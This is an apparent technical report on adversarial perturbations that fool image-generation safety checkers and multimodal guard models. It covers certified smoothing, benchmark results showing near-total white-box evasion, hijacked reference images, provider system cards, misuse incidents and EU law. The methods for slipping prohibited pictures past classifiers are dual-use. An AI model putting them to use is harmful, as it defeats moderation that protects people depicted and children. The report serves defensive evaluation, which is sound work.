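An operator does not need to settle this dispute to obtain a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives this answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, and there are only two classes. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

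R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst case, which is the classifier that a given perturbation reverses most easily among all those consistent with the observed p. This classifier is linear, with its weights aligned with the perturbation, as in the opening example. Because the guarantee holds even in this case, it holds for any network, however irregular. The program can only estimate p from a sample, so Cohen and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong.

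Their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, show the trade-off that comes with the guarantee. The last column, calculated for a picture of 150,528 values, gives the change per value on a scale of 0 to 255 if the perturbation is spread evenly.

| Certified radius R | Correct and certified | Correct without perturbation | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 |
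| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

The perturbation in the worked example has a Euclidean norm of 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9, which is beyond the last row. A checker might do considerably better because it has two classes instead of 1,000, but these figures do not show how much better.

Running a smoothed checker would also take a lot of computing power. A prediction from 100 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, so checking 4 billion pictures a week would require about 1,000 of their processors running around the clock. With 100 copies, the program also gave no answer for 12% of ordinary test pictures because the vote was too close. An operator who blocked all of these would refuse many harmless pictures, but letting them through would make attacks easier, since a perturbation would only have to make the vote close.

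For checkers that use CLIP, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. They prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the clean picture's embedding and the averaged embedding of its perturbed version, and give the radius within which this similarity stays at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees, but 0.7 degrees was enough to undo the block in the two-dimensional example. Protecting such a borderline decision would require a bound of about 0.9999. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend smoothing to models that produce text, and calculate that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples can be enough with little loss.

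A certificate guarantees only that the decision stays the same for changes within the stated budget. The decision may still be wrong, so a prohibited picture that the checker already accepts can have a valid certificate. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new composition or style. Repainting a photograph might change each pixel value by 0.1 on average, which means a Euclidean norm of at least 39, thirteen times the largest radius in the table. Raising σ enough to cover such changes would add so much noise that it obscured the content. Certification therefore does not help with the painted and grid versions that Qu and colleagues tested.

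### From the equations to a working checker

Only experiments can determine the entries of J for a real encoder and a picture's distance from the threshold, because both vary from picture to picture.

In a hosted generator, the user cannot alter the finished picture before the check, so a perturbation of the latent must still work after decoding. For small changes, D(z + δ) ≈ D(z) + Kδ, where K contains the rates at which each pixel value changes with each number in the latent. The latent contains far fewer numbers than the picture, so Kδ can produce only a small fraction of all possible pixel changes. The noise-like pattern that works best against the checker may not be among them, because the decoder learned to produce natural-looking pictures.

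This limits an attacker but does not rule out success. Gilmer and colleagues found errors even when they searched only the spheres themselves, where all the ordinary data lie. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples among inputs within the natural range of the data. A decoder that produces only natural-looking pictures could therefore still produce some that the checker misjudges.

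## Laboratory tests on finished images

The most direct way to measure how small a change reverses a real checker's decision is to start with an existing image. With white-box access to the classifier, the experimenter computes a perturbation, adds it to the pixels and runs the classifier again. Because no generator is involved, only the perturbation budget limits the changes to the pixels. The test also doesn't involve prompt checks, account limits or the provider's servers.

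A classifier that withstood an attacker with full white-box access in the laboratory should also withstand one who knows less. A laboratory failure is less informative, because a user of a hosted service may not be able to cause it.

### Ten thousand labelled pictures

The broadest comparison comes from Qu and colleagues. They wrote 158 search terms covering eleven categories of unsafe content and used them to search LAION-5B, which indexes billions of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of generated pictures, most of them from Stable Diffusion. The searches returned 12,932 different images. Two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third labelled those they disagreed on.

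They then discarded the 2,786 images that nobody could classify, leaving 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. This removed 29% of the images from Lexica but only 13% of those from the web, so the generated images in the test are probably clearer cases than a generator's ordinary output.

The researchers attacked seven open classifiers. Four use CLIP's image encoder: Q16, Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, a detector that LAION uses to screen its own datasets, and MultiHeaded, which was trained on 800 generated images. NudeNet's whole-image classifier is a smaller network that its developers trained from scratch on about 160,000 images. The other two, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, are general multimodal models. The researchers tested GPT-4V's accuracy but did not attack it.

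### Accuracy before any attack

The accuracy tests report F1. If TP is the number of prohibited pictures that the classifier blocks, FP the number of permitted pictures that it blocks and FN the number of prohibited pictures that it misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For the invented checker from the first section, with its threshold at 0.5, this gives 176 / (176 + 27 + 12) ≈ 0.82.

On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion checker scored 0.833 on real pictures but 0.727 on generated ones, even though it was built to inspect generated pictures. LAION's detector fell from 0.783 on real pictures to 0.678 on generated ones, and NudeNet fell from 0.650 to 0.596. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. This pattern fits Qu and colleagues' explanation that classifiers do worse on kinds of pictures they weren't trained on.

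Of the 510 real pictures in this category, 352 were prohibited, as were 331 of the 544 generated ones. A baseline program that blocked every picture would therefore have an F1 score of 0.817 on the real set and 0.757 on the generated set. The Stable Diffusion checker scores slightly higher than this baseline on real pictures and lower on generated ones. The checker can still be useful, because F1 doesn't count harmless pictures correctly let through, and harmless pictures make up most of a generator's traffic. But the baseline also drops by 0.06 between the two sets, solely because a smaller share of the generated pictures is prohibited, so the different mix of pictures could account for part of the checker's drop.

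F1 also depends on how the experimenter runs the classifier. *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a competing moderation system, tested Google's ShieldGemma 2 on the same category and measured an F1 of 76.68%, whereas the model's developers had reported 64.2%. The paper suggests that the threshold, prompt wording or test set composition might explain the gap. The gap is larger than the drop in F1 from real to generated pictures, even though neither test used perturbed images.

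### Accuracy under attack

For the robustness test, Qu and colleagues drew three random samples of 500 pictures that the classifier being tested had labelled correctly. They then added four kinds of perturbation, one random noise and three computed from gradients. No perturbation could change any pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half steps out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of perturbed pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly.

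The paper's main figures are averages over all four perturbations. Conventional classifiers had a robust accuracy of 0.299 to 0.507 on real pictures and 0.290 to 0.444 on generated ones. The multimodal models had 0.563 to 0.725 on real pictures and 0.634 to 0.666 on generated ones. The table compares these averages with the result for whichever perturbation did the most damage.

| Classifier | Average, real | Average, generated | Worst case, real | Worst case, generated |
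|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.413 | 0.355 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Q16 | 0.417 | 0.357 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.507 | 0.408 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| LAION detector | 0.507 | 0.444 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.563 | 0.634 | 0.163 | 0.324 |
| LLaVA | 0.725 | 0.666 | 0.458 | 0.469 |

The averages greatly overstate how robust the conventional classifiers are. Random noise almost never changed their decisions, so a classifier that failed on every adversarial image would still average about 0.25. An attacker with white-box access would use the most effective method. Against that method, all five conventional classifiers got almost every image wrong, with changes that a person would hardly notice.

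Qu and colleagues conclude that a classifier built on a large pre-trained model is more robust than one trained from scratch, because NudeNet had the lowest average score. This holds for the simplest attack, a single step along the sign of the gradient, which left NudeNet with a score of 0.105 on real pictures and the CLIP-based classifiers with 0.497 to 0.707. Pre-training makes no practical difference against an attacker who takes more than one step.

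The multimodal models did better, but their figures are only upper limits on their robustness. On real pictures, the attack that had reduced the conventional classifiers to almost zero left LLaVA with 0.712, while another method at the same budget left it with 0.458. The first attack evidently missed many perturbations that would have worked. A picture is safe only if every method fails on it, so the share that would survive all three attacks is at most 0.458. Part of the apparent robustness may come from the difficulty of the attack, which has to steer a multimodal model towards a particular answer instead of just lowering a score.

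The same caution applies to the paper's own classifier, a version of LLaVA that the researchers fine-tuned on their labelled pictures. It averaged 0.952 on held-out pictures from the benchmark and 0.912 on a separate set of generated pictures. Under the most damaging perturbation, it still scored 0.926 and 0.884. But the fine-tuning included no perturbed pictures, and the attacks were the same ones that had apparently fallen short against the original LLaVA. An attack designed for the fine-tuned model might do considerably better. If the scores held up against such an attack, an operator could build a nearly robust checker with ordinary training data.

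### Are generated pictures closer to the boundary?

Every classifier except InstructBLIP had a lower average robust accuracy on generated pictures than on real ones, and Qu and colleagues argue that generated pictures lie closer to the decision boundary. The linear approximation from the previous section shows what this involves. For a blocked picture with score s and threshold t, the smallest change per pixel value that reverses the decision is roughly

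e* ≈ (s − t) / Σ|∂s/∂xᵢ|.

A picture can be easy to push across the threshold because its score is already close to it or because its score changes sharply when the pixels change. The researchers found that in four conventional classifiers, successful adversarial examples tended to have lower confidence scores, as did generated pictures as a group. The same perturbation also increased the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, more on generated pictures than on non-generated ones. For LAION's detector, typical confidence was about the same in both groups, but generated pictures were easier to attack, so greater sensitivity to pixel changes probably accounts for much of the difference there.

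Qu and colleagues attribute these results to training on real photographs, but one result in their table is hard to reconcile with that explanation. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated pictures and classified generated sexual content better than real. Yet its robust accuracy fell from 0.507 on real pictures to 0.408 on generated ones, the largest drop of any classifier. Something about the generated pictures may be responsible. Qu and colleagues measured more noise and complexity in them, but did not test whether this causes the vulnerability. The pictures came mostly from one generator, so the finding may not extend to current generators.

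For an operator the whole effect is secondary. Against the most damaging attack, the conventional classifiers failed on both kinds of picture.

### How many of the errors let prohibited pictures through?

An attack in this benchmark counts as successful if it gets a prohibited image accepted or a harmless one blocked. Only the first kind of error defeats a safety checker, and the results don't separate the two.

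This hardly matters for the conventional classifiers, because nearly all the prohibited pictures must have got past them. Their highest worst-case robust accuracy was 0.003. If only one in ten of the sampled pictures was prohibited, at most 3% of the prohibited pictures could have remained blocked, even if every picture still classified correctly was prohibited. If the share was 40%, as in the benchmark overall, the limit is below 1%.

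LLaVA's robust accuracy of 0.458 is hard to interpret without knowing how its sample was split between prohibited and permitted images. If 40% of the images were prohibited, the figure would be consistent with all of them getting through or none of them. An operator therefore cannot use it to estimate how often a perturbation would get prohibited content past such a model.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, report the two directions separately. They took neutral and plainly explicit pictures from a public dataset and changed each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, about three times the limit Qu and colleagues used. The attack moved each picture's embedding towards those of the opposite class, using the image encoder's gradients but no knowledge of the component that turns the embedding into a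 decision.

The attack reduced the share of explicit pictures that LAION's detector caught from 99.6% to 28.2%. When the researchers also used the gradients of the small classifier on top of the encoder, the detector caught none. This agrees with the near-zero result for the same detector in the earlier benchmark and settles the question of direction for it, since prohibited pictures get through essentially every time under white-box access.

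### A more robust encoder

Croce and colleagues also tested a defence, a version of CLIP trained against perturbations. The training needs neither labels nor captions. Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ the new one, which starts as a copy. For each training picture x, the program searches within a budget ε for the perturbation that maximises

‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

and then adjusts φ to make this distance smaller. The new encoder thus learns to place a perturbed picture close to where the original encoder placed the clean one. Because the embedding space stays roughly the same, a developer can in principle swap the new encoder into an existing system that uses CLIP, including one that compares pictures with stored phrases. The similarities would still shift somewhat, so the developer would have to set the thresholds again.

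The researchers classified each picture by finding the most similar picture in a small labelled collection and copying its label. They ran this method with an ordinary CLIP encoder and with the robust one. They also combined the robust version with LAION's detector, blocking a picture if either flagged it. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Harmless, passed | Explicit, caught | Harmless, passed under attack | Explicit, caught under attack |
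|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION detector and robust CLIP | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

With the same classification method, the robust encoder raises the share of explicit pictures caught under attack from 4.2% to 82.8%. To check that a weak attack was not making the encoder look more robust than it is, the researchers tested it on a separate task, judging which of two pictures more closely resembles a third. Its robust accuracy stayed at 74.3% when they used twenty times as many attack steps, and an attack that uses no gradients found no further errors.

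The 91.0% for the combined detector is less reliable. The researchers attacked its two parts separately and counted an explicit picture as caught if at least one part withstood its own attack. This gives a reasonable lower limit, since a single perturbation that fools both parts is harder to find than one for each, but only if the separate attacks were as strong as possible. The attack on LAION's detector was weaker than that, because an attacker with full access can reduce its 28.2% to zero. That would leave only the robust encoder's 82.8%, which an attacker who also knew the labelled collection might lower too.

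The combined detector also wrongly blocked more harmless pictures, 10.4% compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector. The true rate for a generator could be higher still, because the test pictures were either neutral or explicit, with none that were merely suggestive. Croce and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for cleaning a training dataset, where wrongly discarding a picture does almost no harm. The tradeoff looks much worse for an image service, because each error would mean refusing a paying user.

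In another experiment, they started with a nearly blank grey image and altered its pixels until its embedding matched that of a real photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise to a person, although its embedding had a similarity of about 0.99 to the photograph's. With the robust encoder, the photograph's subject, colours and small details reappeared. The robust encoder's judgements of which pictures look alike also matched people's more often than ordinary CLIP's did (90.6% against 87.2%). These results fit the view of Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training picks up patterns people do not see. They also suggest that a robust checker need not be worse at judging content in every respect, although the robust encoders were less accurate on ordinary classification tasks.

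In all four rows of the table, getting a harmless picture blocked was easier than getting an explicit one accepted. If other classifiers behave the same way, a result that combines the two kinds of attack will somewhat overstate how often prohibited pictures get through.

### Newer guard models

Developers increasingly use guard models, which are multimodal models fine-tuned to apply a written safety policy. Meta tested one of its own, Llama Guard 3 Vision, before release. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) took 100 harmful conversations that included a picture and, with white-box access, perturbed the picture to make the model classify the conversation as safe.

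When the model judged the user's prompt, text and picture together, it wrongly accepted 21% of the prompts before the attack and 70% after changes to the picture of up to 8 steps out of 255. If the prompts it wrongly accepted before the attack were still accepted afterwards, the attack reversed about 62% of its correct rejections. With no limit on the change, wrong acceptances rose only to 82%, presumably because the harmful text was still there. When the model judged the chatbot's written reply, changes of up to 8 steps raised wrong acceptances from 6% to 22%, since the attacker had altered the picture but not the reply.

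This is the direction of error that matters for a safety checker, but Llama Guard 3 Vision screens conversations, not the output of image generators. A checker that sees only a finished picture has no text to analyze, so the first result probably applies to it more closely. With 100 examples, the 70% figure has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way.

Chi and colleagues did not try to make the model reject safe conversations, which they wrote "does not seem to be a useful goal." Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They argue that someone could post slightly altered holiday photographs online, and that people who later uploaded them to a service would get baffling refusals. The researchers used white-box access to Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other guard models to perturb 200 everyday pictures, moving each picture's embedding towards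 those of unsafe pictures. They then paired the pictures with user requests they had not used to compute the perturbations.

Without perturbations, the four models flagged at most 0.4% of these harmless requests. They flagged 70% to 81% with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, and 76% to 86% with changes of up to 16 steps. Shi and colleagues call both changes imperceptible, although their measure of visible difference, where 0 means identical, rose from 0.21 at the 8-step limit to 0.31 at the 16-step limit. Compressing or blurring the image before the check helped only a little, and 61% to 71% of the attacks at the 8-step limit still worked against Llama Guard 3 Vision.

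Fine-tuning for safety classification therefore does not by itself make a multimodal model robust, which is another reason to doubt the 0.952 that Qu and colleagues reported for their fine-tuned LLaVA, although their budget was about a third as large. These results also don't measure how often the guard models would accept perturbed prohibited pictures. Croce and colleagues' tests of detectors suggest that this rate would be lower.

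*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) scored several guard models under five policies without any perturbation, and the scores for the larger version of LlavaGuard ranged from 17 to 66 out of 100. So a robustness figure measured under one policy may not hold under another.

The perturbations that Shi and colleagues computed also rarely transferred between guard models. Pictures that fooled one model fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, probably because the models use different image encoders. The attack was not designed to work on several models at once, so these rates do not show that a perturbation designed to transfer would fail.

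## What users of hosted generators can alter and what providers disclose

A customer of a hosted generator cannot alter the finished picture before the safety check, as the laboratory experimenters did, because the picture stays on the provider's computers until the check is over. How far the laboratory results apply to a working service therefore depends on who controls each stage of generation and checking.

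### Who controls each input

People use image generators in three ways. Hosted users work in the provider's own product, such as ChatGPT. Others use a third-party application, which forwards their requests to the provider's generator. Operators of open models run downloaded software on their own computers.

Most users of hosted generators can supply more than a prompt. The seed is the number the program uses to calculate the starting noise. A mask marks the part of an uploaded image that the generator should change, and a reference image shows a subject or style for the new picture to follow. Custom weights are retrained or additional parts of the network, which can, for example, make the generator draw a particular character.

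| Input | Hosted user | Third-party application | Operator of an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, but the provider may rewrite it | Yes, but the provider may rewrite it | Yes |
| Seed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Uploaded image | Yes, if the service offers editing | Yes, including its customers' images | Yes |
| Mask | Often | Often | Yes |
| Reference image | Often | Often | Yes |
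| Custom weights | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Latent | No | No | Yes |
| Finished pixels | Only after the check | Only after the provider's check | Yes, at any time |

Individual services differ, and providers have been adding controls. OpenAI's Images 2.6, released in November 2026, lets developers mark the exact area of a picture to change, which Mediasat reports was previously possible only in ChatGPT. They can also set how much the model plans a scene before drawing it. According to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026), the service can store reference images, so users don't have to upload them again for each picture.

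None of these controls gives the user access to the latent or to the finished pixels before the check. Changing the seed replaces the whole grid of starting noise with another random grid, so the user can try many starting points but cannot adjust individual numbers in any of them.

### Why few people both can and need to deceive the checker

Users of a hosted generator gain nothing by perturbing its pictures, because the checker has already accepted any picture they receive, and they never receive the ones it blocks. Qu and colleagues made five conventional classifiers fail almost completely, but that does not mean that someone typing prompts into a hosted service could cause the same failure.

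Someone who runs an open model has all the access those experiments assumed but does not need to compute a perturbation, because switching off the checker is far easier.

A third-party application receives the picture after the provider's check and can then run its own. Its customers cannot alter the picture before either check. The application's developer could remove its own check but not the provider's. Under OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, a guide for developers on preventing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), developers are responsible for ensuring that their users comply with the law.

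Perturbations still matter when users upload images for editing, pass on pictures that somebody else has manipulated, or post finished pictures to a platform that runs its own classifier.

### Uploads used for editing

A user who uploads a photograph controls every pixel of it. If the service checks uploads, the laboratory tests on finished images apply quite directly to that check, although the user normally lacks the classifier's weights. The output check is harder to reach because the generator redraws the picture, and a pattern added to the upload may not survive. The clearest exception is that some editing programs copy the area outside the mask from the upload into the result, so the user controls some of the pixels that the output checker receives.

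An altered upload can also act on the generator instead of the checker. In *AdvI2I*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who submits a harmless-looking instruction with a picture slightly altered to steer an editing model towards prohibited content. They argue that attackers have reason to use images because adversarial prompts are easy to spot. In their tests, five kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded 76% of the time on average without a filter. Rejecting text to which a language model assigned low probability reduced this to 18%, and using a language model to check for explicit terms and nonsense reduced it to about 9%.

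These figures overstate how well filters block attacks made through the prompt text. Many of the prompts contained obvious gibberish, and their designers had not tried to beat these particular filters. A language model would not assign a low probability to a fluent, seemingly innocent prompt. Still, hosted services run language models on incoming requests, so a perturbation that leaves the prompt looking ordinary would avoid one layer of defence.

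Providers screen uploads. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes analyzing the prompt and the uploaded picture together to detect malicious edits, which can catch requests where each is harmless alone but the combination is not. Runway, which offers video and image generation, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it compares all user-provided content with databases of known abuse images and runs a classifier to detect new ones. People review everything these tools flag. This can correct false positives but does not help against a successful perturbation, because nobody reviews a picture that the tools have wrongly accepted.

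### An innocent user with a manipulated picture

The person who uploads a manipulated picture may not know that anyone has altered it. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) describes a "hijacking attack" on generators with an IP-Adapter, a component that lets a diffusion model take a picture as part of the prompt. The IP-Adapter passes the picture through an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, and feeds the resulting numbers to the network that removes noise.

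The attacker takes a harmless picture that people might use as a reference, such as a popular painting, and adds a perturbation that moves its embedding close to that of an explicit picture. The attacker then posts the altered copy online, and someone who wants to imitate the painting's style downloads it and submits it to an image service. The picture looks normal to this user, but the generator responds much as if it had received the explicit one.

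Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the open-source image encoders the service uses and does not need the weights of the generator or the checker. The attacker never contacts the service, so account limits do not restrict the attack. The provider cannot distinguish the hijacked user from other users.

In the formal version of the problem, the attacker wants an ideal checker to flag the result as often as possible, so the attack does not try to deceive the output checker. If the service blocks the picture, the user learns that a harmless request produced something prohibited. Chen and colleagues expect some users to conclude that the provider has built a generator biased towards sexual content. An innocent user could also accumulate flagged queries. A better output checker would spare users the explicit picture, but they would still not get the one they asked for. The researchers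 therefore explore making the IP-Adapter's encoder more robust.

Their experiments support the technical part of this scenario, and they report that the method also worked on two live services. Other parts are less certain. The user has to choose the manipulated copy over the clean ones, and the perturbation has to survive transmission. Chen and colleagues assume that the image is sent in a lossless format, but many websites recompress posted images. Compression might not be much of a defense, judging by Shi and colleagues' results with guard models, but they attacked a different kind of system. The expected damage to the provider's reputation depends on how users interpret a refusal, which is harder to predict than the generator's output.

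Shi and colleagues' altered holiday photographs cause a similar problem, but there the refusal is a false positive because the perturbation makes the guard model misclassify a harmless picture. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the refusal is correct because the generator has produced an explicit picture. A provider investigating complaints would have to look at the blocked outputs to tell which had happened.

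### Finished pictures posted elsewhere

Someone with a finished picture can change any pixel before posting it to a social network or another moderated platform, so the platform's classifier receives exactly what the poster chose to send. This is the closest real counterpart to the laboratory tests, except that the platform usually keeps its classifier's weights private. This case concerns platform moderation more than generator safety, because the picture's origin makes little difference and could be an open model with no checker.

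Little is public about safety classifiers, including those used for child safety. According to *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* (Tech Policy Press), fewer than five commercial classifiers can recognise abuse images that are not already in a database, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses. Because there are so few, a weakness in one could affect many platforms.

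OpenAI added a free classifier for vetted organisations in November 2026. It gives each image a risk score that reviewers can use to decide what to examine first. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in early internal evaluations it flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing system while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result because the same number of abusive images in a list 52% as long makes their share 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as large.

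El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts in a test on images from real use. The other 28% were wrong or unconfirmed. These figures don't measure how many abusive images the classifier missed, which is the number a successful perturbation would increase. Finding as many images as the existing system is reassuring only if that system finds most of them.

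### What system cards report about output checks

OpenAI's 2026 system cards give more detail about its output checks. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, says that OpenAI has used text and image classifiers among its safety measures since it launched image generation in GPT-4o in 2025.

The Images 2.0 card gives separate results for the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons about the request before drawing. An automated grader judged that 464 of 6,944 pictures (6.7%) broke the rules in this mode, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The image-layer check caught 76.9% of the prohibited pictures in thinking mode and 87.3% in the ordinary mode. With the prompt-layer check included, the shares were 87.5% and 96.1%, respectively.

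The image check thus performed worse in thinking mode, yet the share of all generated pictures that were both prohibited and undetected was almost the same, at 0.84% (58 of 6,944) compared with 0.87% (27 of 3,112). OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn bad requests into safe pictures, which leaves fewer prohibited ones to catch. The prohibited pictures that remain may well be harder to recognise. The training also hinders attackers who use perturbations, because deceiving the checker is useless if the generator has drawn something harmless.

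*A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, found a similar difference between two other hosted generators. Google's Nano Banana Pro often modified prompts to produce safer pictures. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 relied more on blocking, and when a request got past its filters, the result tended to be highly toxic. A service that relies more on blocking depends much more on its checker. On the same benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, which come from different prompts and a different grader.

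In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI no longer reports the layers separately. Each provocative prompt has one of three outcomes: a safe picture, a block at any stage, or an unsafe picture that the user would see. The table gives the results for Sunburst, the more detailed of the two 2.5 models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of blocks divided by the sum of blocks and unsafe pictures shown.

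| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked, as a share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The last column probably overstates how well the checks work, because some of the blocked prompts might have led to safe pictures. But the categories clearly depend on blocking to very different degrees. The generator produced a safe picture in most cases for violence, while nearly all the protection against sexual content came from blocking, so a perturbation that reliably evaded the output check would do the most damage there. The card does not show how much of the blocking happened before a picture was generated.

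The samples are small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with Sunburst producing an unsafe picture for one prompt, the faster Flare model for two and Images 2.0 for four. With one failure in 193, the true rate could be nearly 3%. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant. Comparisons between cards are also unreliable. The 2.5 card lists a rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, about twice the rate in that model's own card, presumably because the tests differ.

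Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card gives a false-positive rate. For biological hazards, OpenAI tested its monitor on 772 images and found error rates comparable to those of its text monitors, according to the 2.0 card, which does not give the rates.

Neither card mentions perturbed images. Both use "adversarial" for prompts that OpenAI designed to produce prohibited pictures. One category in the 2.5 card includes requests based on images, but the card does not indicate that anyone altered those images to mislead a model. OpenAI may have tested perturbed images without publishing the results. The 2.5 card warns that its findings apply to a fixed set of prompts. A fixed set of ordinary requests cannot measure how well a checker resists an attacker who computes perturbations against that particular checker.

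### Reported misuse

The best-known misuse of 2026 involved a service that accepted requests it should have refused. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* describes worldwide outrage over non-consensual nudes produced with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays reporting by Politico, Grok briefly allowed people on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

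"Nudifier" sites, which digitally undress people in photographs, exist to make such images, so their users have no checker to deceive.

In a third incident, the British security company Mindgard reported in June 2026 that a slight change to a popular, apparently harmless prompt made ChatGPT produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) says that OpenAI acted after learning of the findings. Mindgard's staff were testing the product, so the incident shows a weakness that others could have exploited but does not prove that anyone did. It also supports the doubt about text filters, since they have little to detect in a prompt that reads naturally.

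None of these incidents involved someone using an adversarial perturbation to get a prohibited picture past a hosted checker. Chen and colleagues report an attack on live services, but it was research intended to trigger prohibited output, not to hide it from a checker.

These incidents cannot show how common misuse by perturbation is. A rejected attempt leaves a flagged query, but a successful one looks to the provider like an ordinary request unless a later review catches it. Victims and journalists see the picture but usually cannot tell how its maker got it past the checks. Such misuse is probably rare at present, because using an open model without a checker, a nudifier site or a reworded prompt to get a prohibited picture takes less skill. That could change if providers close the easier routes.

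### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

Law is one thing that may close them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It adds two prohibitions, one concerning realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and the other concerning child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) confirms.

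The ban applies to more than nudifier sites. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that it binds a provider if the system's purpose is to make the prohibited material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A general image generator can meet the second condition. According to Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026), providers may not offer these systems in the EU without adequate technical safeguards that prevent the prohibited material. The ban also covers people who use a system to make this material, so the operator of an open model who switches off the checker for this purpose breaks the law.

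It is not settled how much resistance to perturbations counts as adequate. When anyone can copy and reuse a prompt, the outcome is plainly reproducible. The outcome is less clearly reproducible when someone computes a perturbation for a single photograph with white-box access to a particular classifier, although the published research makes it hard to call the risk unforeseeable. Editing is likely to matter most, because a picture of an identifiable private person usually starts with an uploaded photograph. The European Commission's draft guidelines on how the bans apply are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times.

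Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. However, UA.News reports that when the ban took effect, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites in the EU were still accessible that day.

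## Experiments with perturbed input images

When someone uploads a picture for editing, the output check inspects the edited picture and never sees the upload itself. A perturbation of the upload can get a prohibited result past this check only if its effect survives the generator. An editing model based on latent diffusion encodes the uploaded picture x, uses the latent to guide denoising along with the instruction y and random starting noise r, and decodes the result. If G stands for the denoising stage, the checker receives

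D(G(E(x + δ), y, r)),

whereas in the laboratory tests on finished images it received x + δ directly.

### How a perturbation can survive the generator

Each stage can weaken the perturbation. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture, the encoder of the first Stable Diffusion models turns 786,432 pixel values into 16,384 numbers, so many pixel patterns barely change the latent. The denoising network is trained to turn noisy latents into latents of natural pictures, and it tends to replace a faint, unnatural pattern with a more ordinary one. If the user supplies a mask, the network also redraws the masked area. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the perturbation has to work with noise the attacker cannot know in advance, unless the attacker can optimize the noise as well.

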